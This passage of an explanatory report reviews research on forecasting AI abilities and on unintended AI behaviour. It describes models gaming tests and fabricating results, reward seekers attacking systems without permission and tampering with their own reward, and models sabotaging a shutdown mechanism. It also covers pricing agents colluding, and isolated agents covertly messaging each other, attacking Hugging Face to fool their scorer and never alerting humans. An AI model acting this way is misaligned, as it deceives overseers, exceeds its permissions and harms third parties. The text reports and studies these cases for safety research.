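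Another approach pools the results of many existing models. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models from a public leaderboard on six tests, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores did not jump sharply on any of the twelve tests, which supports the view that jumps partly reflect how few models researchers usually compare. But the pooled curves are of limited use for forecasting, because further gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones, where some scores fell.

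Wu and Lo (2024) grouped test questions by difficulty and looked at how existing models scored on each group. As models grew, their scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while their scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the average stayed flat and then rose sharply. Wu and Lo fitted a separate curve to each group and forecast the jump better than the standard method did. However, they had to use past results to sort the questions, and they worked mainly with multiple-choice tests.

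Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model, which means giving it extra training on the task in question. Zhao and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues (2024) found this can make an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. This suggests that the smaller model had enough capacity but had been trained on too few examples. The result gives developers early warning that the ability is within reach, but they still have to work out when a model without the extra training will gain it, and they have to know which ability to train for.

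Experts have also misjudged why the largest models of their day failed at some tasks. In 2020 GPT-3, even with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one version of a test of what words mean in context. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be to blame, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. By 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had beaten chance on the same test without that change. GPT-3's developers had suspected the design when the problem was size, and anyone who relied on their diagnosis would have expected larger models of the same kind to keep failing.

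### Forecasts during a training run

Forecasters have more evidence once training is under way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and showed the first 20% of each to forecasters including 11 language models and conventional statistical methods. On a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves, barely ahead of a curve-fitting program at 0.62. On the noisier scores from reinforcement learning, it scored 0.43, against 0.13 for curve fitting. None of the methods, including models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could reliably pick out the runs that would eventually fail. These forecasts were of loss and reward, which are easier to predict than a new ability.

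In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) directly forecasts when a network will become able to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, a task much like the repetition task in the Pythia experiments. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their seeds. In each network, a head that attends to the previous token formed first, and the ability followed about 975 steps later, between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. He calibrated a forecast on half of the networks, and its window of about 300 steps was right for all 15 of the others. He then fixed the rule before applying it to new runs, where it was right for 10 out of 10 wider networks and 9 out of 10 networks learning a different artificial language. A rule based on the loss ranked the original 30 runs just as well, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

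Howe also built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, and trained ten networks on it that could not acquire the ability. His warning sign appeared in all ten. Combining it with an early trace of the behaviour removed the false alarms. The method may well be valuable for abilities whose inner workings researchers already understand, if it carries over to large models, which nobody has shown. There is no known warning sign for an ability that nobody has studied.

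### Before training starts

Before training a large model, a developer can estimate its final loss if she has tuned her small models thoroughly and doesn't extrapolate too far. She can also make a reasonable guess at how well the model will do on some abilities that she can name and score with partial credit, especially if the training data stays the same. She should test with enough questions to distinguish a score of 0.1% from zero, because a score of 0.1% may be the start of a steep rise.

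She can't know in advance whether a single training run will be lucky. The small experiments suggest that luck matters most for abilities near the limit of what a model of that size can learn, since larger networks succeeded more consistently. To measure the odds, she would have to train the large model many times.

She also can't forecast an ability that she has not thought of testing. Wei and colleagues point out that developers do not explicitly train for most of the tasks that language models can do on request, and probably don't know the full range of them. How well a model does a task also depends on how people ask. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before the answer improved results on maths problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. A developer who had tried this on a much smaller model would have seen no benefit, and might reasonably have concluded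 that the method didn't work.

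## Why do trained systems do things their designers did not intend?

Training fits a model to a score or a set of examples, and these may not capture what its developer intended. For example, a model that can write a working program can usually also write one that only passes the tests. So even a developer who correctly forecast every ability of her next model would not know how the model would use them.

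### A high score by the wrong route

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses the term specification gaming for a model that satisfies the letter of its training but not the spirit.

In the best-known early case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

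Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but it is harder to see when an agent writes software and automatic tests supply the score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, though it gave no percentage. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted the expected answer instead of working it out.

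The cheating made the result of the evaluation nearly meaningless. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol's figure was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

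Anthropic has published percentages, which a web page called *Reward Hacking* summarises. Its testers gave two Claude models tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, with and without an instruction not to hack:

| Task and model | Hacked without the instruction | Hacked with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
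| Using a computer's screen, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

These rates come from impossible tasks, which make hacking more likely, so they don't measure how often models hack in ordinary work. In these tests, the newer model hacked less. Telling a model not to hack is an unreliable remedy, since Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the screen tasks with that instruction than without it.

### Why more training on a flawed score can do harm

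A flawed score can be perfectly useful for a while. Suppose a company trains a model to answer complaints and scores it by how many customers out of 100 don't write back. Some stay silent because the model solved their problem, others because its reply put them off. Suppose also that each solved problem is worth one point to the company and each customer put off costs it one. With invented numbers, training might go like this:

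| Amount of training | Problems solved | Customers put off | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Moderate | 60 | 5 | 65 | 55 |
| Heavy | 65 | 25 | 90 | 40 |
| Very heavy | 60 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, because solving easy complaints is the simplest way to keep customers quiet. Once mostly hard complaints remain, sending discouraging replies is an easier way to raise the score. Between moderate and very heavy training, the score rises by 35 points while the true value falls by 35. If the company looked only at the score, it would choose the model with the lowest true value in the table.

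Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one model stand in for human judgement, trained other models to imitate its ratings, and used the imitations to choose among answers. When they picked the best of a number of answers by the imitation's rating, the gain in the original model's rating followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

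Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would usually write, and α and β are positive constants. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at *d* = α/β. To stop near the peak, a developer needs some measure of true value other than the score she is optimising. If that measure were easy to obtain, she would have little need for the flawed score.

### When two aims earn the same reward

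Even when a score measures the right thing, a model trained on it can learn a different goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

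In training, "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" required the same moves and earned the same reward, so adjusting the network according to the score could not favour one over the other. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them towards an aim its developers did not intend. "Aim" here means what the behaviour tends to bring about and doesn't imply that the agent wanted anything.

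Which aim the network learns depends partly on which is easier to learn and partly on luck, as it did when Zhao and colleagues' networks learned different rules for forming English questions. Developers can reduce the problem by varying the training, such as by moving the coin in some levels. But they have to notice that the coin's position matters, and a large training run may contain thousands of such coincidences.

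*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) later reported something similar in a large language model. Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 sets of tasks that the company knew to be hackable. The researchers consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. This training could have taught the model a collection of separate tricks, a general indifference to harm, or a tendency to do whatever raises its score on the task at hand.

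In simulated security tests, the model attacked systems it had no permission to touch, including some it had described as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. An earlier version, from before the reward hacking, never made unauthorised attacks. The model's written reasoning focused on satisfying the grader, and it appeared to behave properly when there was no obvious grader or no harmful action that would have scored well. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Pursuit of a high score on the current task fits this behaviour better than the other possible aims.

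An aim of that sort is hard to detect, because the model may pass a test that has no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to real incidents. In one, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the solutions to their tasks. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In an assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The experiment makes reward hacking a plausible cause, but it can't show what caused incidents in other models with different training.

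Observing a model leaves much the same ambiguity as training it. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The sabotage looked like self-preservation, but other researchers later traced much of it to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task. As with the coin, the only way to separate such explanations is to create a situation in which each would lead to different behaviour.

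### A narrow lesson that spreads

The unwanted behaviour in CoinRun stayed inside the game, but training a language model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave harmfully across many unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Nature published their work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

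Researchers took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and avoid harm, and fine-tuned it on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or called for the eradication of humanity.

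A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how free it was of harmful intent) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and was reasonably coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original rates of misaligned answers were 20% over eight selected questions and 6% over 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how widely the effect spreads, since nobody picked those questions for their results.

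In the most informative part of the experiment, a control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. A model fine-tuned on these examples showed almost no broad misalignment, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The replies differed in what they implied about the assistant, which deceived the user in the original examples but did as the user asked in the control.

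Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, have since found that this control can also produce misaligned answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, on the same teaching examples. It again gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers worded the questions like requests for class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The effect varies between models, and GPT-4o barely showed it, at 0.3%.

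In their recipe experiment, the fish recipes in the training data contained poison and the other recipes were harmless. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer who mixes a few bad examples into a large amount of good data may therefore end up with a model that passes ordinary tests but fails when a prompt happens to include a harmless word associated with the bad examples.

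### Why does it spread?

One explanation is that the model has learned a role. Language models train on text by many kinds of people, so they have to represent what kind of person is speaking. If an assistant gives users flawed code without telling them, the most likely author of that text is someone careless or malicious. Training a model on such text strengthens that character, which then also shapes the model's answers to questions about money and medicine.

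Nadaf looked for such a character inside Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters. As the model reads, its internal state at each token is a list of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf gave it the same replies twice, once introducing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Since the replies were identical, the differences in the numbers came from the description of the speaker. From these differences Nadaf extracted a "persona subspace", a small set of directions in which the numbers shift when the speaker is described as reckless. The directions overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects and existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

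Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples, and 27.7% of its answers to a wide set of questions were misaligned. In a second run, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the model's internal state at every step of training, and the rate fell to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions resulted in a rate of 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona subspace to a model that had received no harmful training. As the amount added increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while a random addition of the same size produced none.

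This is unusually direct evidence, because it changes the suspected cause in both directions and compares each change with a random one. But it comes from one independent researcher working on one fairly small model. Removing the subspace also destroyed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so it may have stopped the model from learning to play any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, about a third of the misalignment went away, so there may be other causes. And in Nadaf's own fine-tuning on code, the version with teaching requests produced no fewer misaligned answers than the original, so the contrast with the security course did not reappear at this scale.

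A rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour that earlier training produced. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code degrades the internal structures on which a model's alignment depends. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. On this account, the model has lost some of the training that kept harmful text out of its answers, rather than learned to be malicious.

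Experiments with harmless data support this view to some extent. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on statements of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned, even though an odd taste in art does not suggest a malicious writer. With harmless but scatological material, the figure was 4.52%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum. Even the answers that readers had rated highest produced some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated answers did.

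Erosion can't easily account for Nadaf's 45.4%, because adding something to an untouched model erases none of its training. The content of the data also mattered in Nadaf's experiments. Bad data from four subjects led to misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a similar amount of harmless data from four subjects. But the two explanations are compatible. Any unusual fine-tuning may slightly weaken the effects of a model's earlier training, and bad examples may then push the model towards a particular character.

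Whichever explanation is right, it seems hard to teach a model the narrow behaviour without also causing broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment mostly grew as models fitted the narrow data better. They tried several schedules for training a model on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

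### When the narrow lesson is cheating

Few developers would train a model on insecure code on purpose, but many train models on tasks that turn out to be hackable. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reports that the effects of learning to reward-hack can spread in the same way. Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from the company's own training. The models that learned to cheat on the tests also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations.

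Anthropic's remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model still learns to hack, but hacking is no longer a sign of bad character because the instructions permit it. If the role explanation is right, learning to hack should then lead to less misbehaviour of other kinds, and MacDiarmid and colleagues did find much less misalignment.

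In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute with four public models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to hack when the instructions described the hacks, even though those instructions also forbade using them. Some runs produced shocking answers on tests of wider misalignment, but the rates were not consistently high, and in several runs most of the increase came from a single test. On two of the tests, misalignment was highest when the researchers used inoculation prompts, the reverse of what Anthropic found, although Golechha and colleagues call this result unclear.

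The researchers who could not fully reproduce Anthropic's result suspect that their models had memorised a handful of hacks, whereas a model that meets many different hacks might learn a general habit of cheating. They also suggest that weaker models may have a weaker sense of which character they are playing, and so may not go from "I did something bad" to "I am bad". They have not yet tested either hypothesis. Still, the incomplete reproduction suggests that something in Anthropic's models or training matters, and outsiders can't check what it is.

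Dubiński and colleagues found a further limit to inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, under an instruction that said it would do so. Afterwards it behaved well without the instruction, but when they restored the instruction and asked about other matters, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written the training lies itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the figure was 11.6%. Inoculation still seems worth using, but a developer who tests the model only without the instruction may think the problem is gone when it is partly hidden.

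### What the rates measure

All these percentages depend on a judge and a cut-off. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers repeatedly, changing only the version of the judging model, the way they combined its scores, and whether an answer exactly on the cut-off counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The treatment of answers exactly on the cut-off can matter because judges give some scores more often than others. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one of them.

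We therefore can't conclude that Nadaf's model was worse than Betley and colleagues' because it scored 27.7% and theirs scored 20%. Comparisons within a study are much safer. Nadaf used the same judge in the same way to score the model with the persona subspace removed and the model with a random subspace removed. Quirks in the judge are unlikely to explain why the first scored 0.0% and the second 27.5%.

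Poor ability can also look like bad intent. If fine-tuning damages a model's knowledge, the model may give dangerous medical advice by mistake. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They fine-tuned eight public models on each of 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training and compared most of the fine-tuned models with versions trained on good answers to the same prompts. They also tested the models' knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions.

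Most of the models became misaligned despite these precautions. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points of ability, which may explain part of its high score, but other models shifted considerably and lost almost no ability. Larger models were not clearly safer. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method reached less of its network.

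The usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but they missed a lot of detail. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions, although discrimination shifted by 0.18. A developer who relied on the questions alone would have concluded that these models were unharmed. A crude test can therefore overlook misalignment as well as exaggerate it.

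Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify some precautions. Their opponents point out that people used demands for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that a single worrying observation justifies monitoring a model and investigating further, but not claiming that the model has intentions. That distinction seems sensible. A hospital can stop using a program that gives dangerous advice without knowing why it does so, but a developer who wants to repair the program needs to know the cause.

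### Is it all just human error?

One simple explanation of these cases is that people write a faulty instruction or score, and the system exploits the fault. The boat race fits this explanation well, since nobody told the agent that finishing mattered. METR also thinks the wording of its tasks can influence how often models cheat.

In a more recent airline customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make a change for a customer that the policy ruled out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour disappeared once the policy's wording made clear that every route to the change was forbidden. The test counted the model's solution as a failure, but Anthropic elsewhere presented it as creative problem solving. A customer and an airline might also disagree about whether it was a failure, which suggests that some "misbehaviour" is a dispute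 over what people wanted.

The view is a useful corrective to talk of scheming machines, and it suggests an easy first remedy, which is to state more clearly what one wants. But clearer wording doesn't always work. Claude Mythos Preview still hacked 20.0% of the impossible coding tasks when the prompt told it not to. In CoinRun, the score was right, because it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. One can reply that the designers made a mistake by always putting the coin at the end of the level. If that counts as a faulty specification, though, the term covers every case in which a system fails to do what people wanted, and it no longer helps anyone predict the next failure.

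Emergent misalignment is the hardest case for the deflationary view. The insecure code was a bad thing to train on, but the examples contained no opinions about Nazis or medicine, so the model had no loophole to exploit on those subjects. To foresee the result, a developer would have had to know how the network connects one kind of behaviour with another, and she could not have learned that by inspecting the training examples. The fishing-trip answers are an even harder case, because even the standard tests did not detect them.

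A company that uses a model can reword its instructions when the model takes them too literally, but it can't change the scores and examples that shaped the model, and usually it can't see them. Only the developer can change those, and Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

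## What new behaviour appears when many AI systems interact?

A developer who thoroughly understands one model could still be surprised when it interacts with other models. The strong claim about groups of AI systems is that they can do things none of their members would do alone, either because no member is able to or because no member tends to.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each lets a program set its daily price. Economists call this kind of competition, in which firms choose prices, Bertrand competition. If both shops cared only about today's sales, they would keep undercutting each other until neither could gain by changing its price alone. This competitive price is close to cost if the goods are identical and somewhat higher if they differ. Both shops would earn more if both charged more, but then each would be tempted to undercut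 the other.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues gave this task to programs that used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Such a program keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total profit that will follow if it charges price *p* in situation *s*. After each round it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\text{profit} + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

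The situation *s* might be the prices both shops charged last time, and *s′* is the situation that follows. The constant α sets how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future profit. The formula has no term for a rival or for cooperating with one.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that pricing programs, given enough time to learn, held their prices above the competitive level through something like a system of reward and punishment. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and this punishment faded over several rounds.

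An invented example shows why this keeps prices up. Two shops each earn 10 a day while both prices are high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 that day, but its rival retaliates, so it earns 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the next four days. Its total over the five days is 38, when it would have earned 50 by leaving its price alone. A program that has tried both will learn to keep its price high.

The pattern depends on the rival reacting to the program's prices. If the other shop kept its price high regardless, undercutting would earn 18 every day, and the same program would learn to undercut. Someone who tested the program only against a fixed price would conclude that it competes hard.

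There were good reasons to doubt that this would happen in real markets. Fish and colleagues point out that Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and that competitors can easily exploit it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, add that later studies found the high prices depended on the programs' settings, the market, and whether both firms used the same algorithm.

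Language models avoid the first problem because they come trained. Fish and colleagues told each model in ordinary words to maximise its firm's long-term profit. They did not suggest colluding or avoiding price wars, or tell the model that its competitor was a computer. The models could communicate only through their prices. Pairs of them quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the result held for GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models in the main experiments.

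Harmless-looking changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much the firms earned. One version repeated that the aim was long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Both led to high prices, but under the first version the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist that owned both. To find out why prices were high, the researchers rewound some simulations and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. The prices that followed were substantially higher, so this reasoning was at least part of the cause.

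Agents can also restrain competition without settling on a high price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents ran firms that sold several goods and chose how much of each to supply. The agents divided up the market.

Bichler and colleagues set a harder test, in which the goods were identical and all the customers went to the cheapest seller. They first paired seven conventional learning algorithms in all 28 possible ways, including each with itself. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had reached competitive prices. But language models that saw the full history of both firms' prices and named a new price every round kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Language models that saw only a summary, and set probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive level.

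The price a program reaches can depend on which program it competes with, so its record in a single market can mislead. On a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest price allowed, two programs running UCB, one of the conventional algorithms, ended at 0.93. When UCB faced a different algorithm, PPO, the price ended at 0.25. Bichler and colleagues draw a similar lesson for competition authorities, which they think must examine how a firm has deployed an agent as well as the agent's model and instructions.

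These markets were all simulated. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta, have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. They also cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing then raised their markups faster than other firms. That is consistent with the experiments, but the firms that adopted AI pricing may differ from their competitors in other ways.

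### A preference that single models did not show

Sellers have a motive for keeping prices high, but in another experiment, groups of agents developed a preference for one outcome even though the agents had no reason to prefer it to another.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used a naming game that researchers had already run with human volunteers. A typical group had 24 agents, all copies of one language model. At each step the researchers picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten as a "name". If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points; if not, each lost 50. The agents could see what had happened in their own last five games. The researchers didn't tell them that they belonged to a group or reward them for agreement across it.

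Few pairs matched at first, but with three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as the small ones.

A two-letter version of the game shows how this works. Agents running on the model Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, and agents that match tend to keep using it.

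An older mathematical model of the game predicts that groups will agree on a letter, and that equally good letters will win equally often over many runs. The language models did not fit the second prediction. Choosing between Q and M, individual Llama 3.1 agents that had not yet played picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Groups of the same agents still settled on M more often than on Q.

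Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to their own past games. Agents that had failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, chose M next 84.8% of the time. Those with the opposite history, Q and then M, chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. These figures would be equal if the agents treated the two letters alike. Averaged over the likely histories, 56.3% of agents chose M in their third game, and feedback from matching then strengthened the preference for M.

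Ashery and colleagues present this as a collective bias among agents that look unbiased in isolation. Agents with no history do look unbiased, but the 84.8% and the 45.1% describe how one agent responds to a given history, so a tester could have found the bias in a single agent by supplying the right history. Knowing which histories to try would have been hard because they come from the whole group's play, so in practice the easiest way to learn which letter a group will favour is to run the group.

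The evidence is less clear with more letters. In the ten-letter game, two of the four models showed an initial preference. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, groups settled on A because single agents overwhelmingly chose A to begin with. Groups can amplify a bias their members already have, as well as produce one that an ordinary test of the members would miss.

A settled convention could also be fragile. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. It took between 2% of the group (one agent in 48) and 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without outside pressure.

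Letters of the alphabet are very different from social norms, and these agents met at random and were all copies of one model. Within those limits, the experiment is strong evidence because the researchers could compare the same agents alone and together and repeat each game many times.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents organised itself while OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and its own isolated virtual computer. It trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, but it intended these agents to have no contact with one another.

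About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

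Some of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. One agent concluded that its own task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

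The agents soon divided up the work. One whose computing budget was running out passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of it, and a few directed the rest.

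Customs also spread, much as letters did in the naming game. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told its peers how to use the mailbox. By the end of the next day other agents were copying the arrangement. The group also developed rules for asking others to hold off and for vetoing a plan.

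These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI in effect describes the group as far from "a perfectly coherent intelligence", and the messages support that description.

Agents also adopted one another's goals. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the results might help the others. A coordinator sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to do the same.

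### Why they did it, and why refusing did not help

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the program that would score their work. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They hoped data stored at Hugging Face would help them fool it.

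The investigators had an AI system sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. The disagreement matters little for judging the agents' conduct, because both motives led to reward hacking.

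The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained their answers, so they could have had full marks from the start without the attack. Sharing information made the group more capable, but it also spread a mistake to hundreds of agents.

As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them soon took part. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent that refused noted that it should stay away from another agent's activity, which it called malicious. OpenAI says that others "walked away" and that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

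Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. According to the AI analysis, some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no easy way to do it.

In one case an objection did work. An agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The vetoing agent had played a leading part in the attack, so it evidently objected to this tactic but not to the project as a whole.

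### How much did the group add?

Single agents had misbehaved before any group formed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes one that faced an impossible task on 8 May and tried on its own to get around its lack of internet access, but failed. Four days later, in another training run, an agent left a note asking if anyone had a file it needed, and other agents began to find such notes and reply.

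OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training with the official collaboration tool. Agents learned that working together helped, and in rare cases they kept doing it on tasks where the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced this behaviour. During one of the training runs for the model chiefly responsible, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance.

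The group's behaviour was therefore partly learned, and anyone who looked at contact between agents could have seen traces of it weeks earlier. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, often because some members sacrificed their own runs. The group also encouraged its members. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope but continued, in part because "peers" were doing it.

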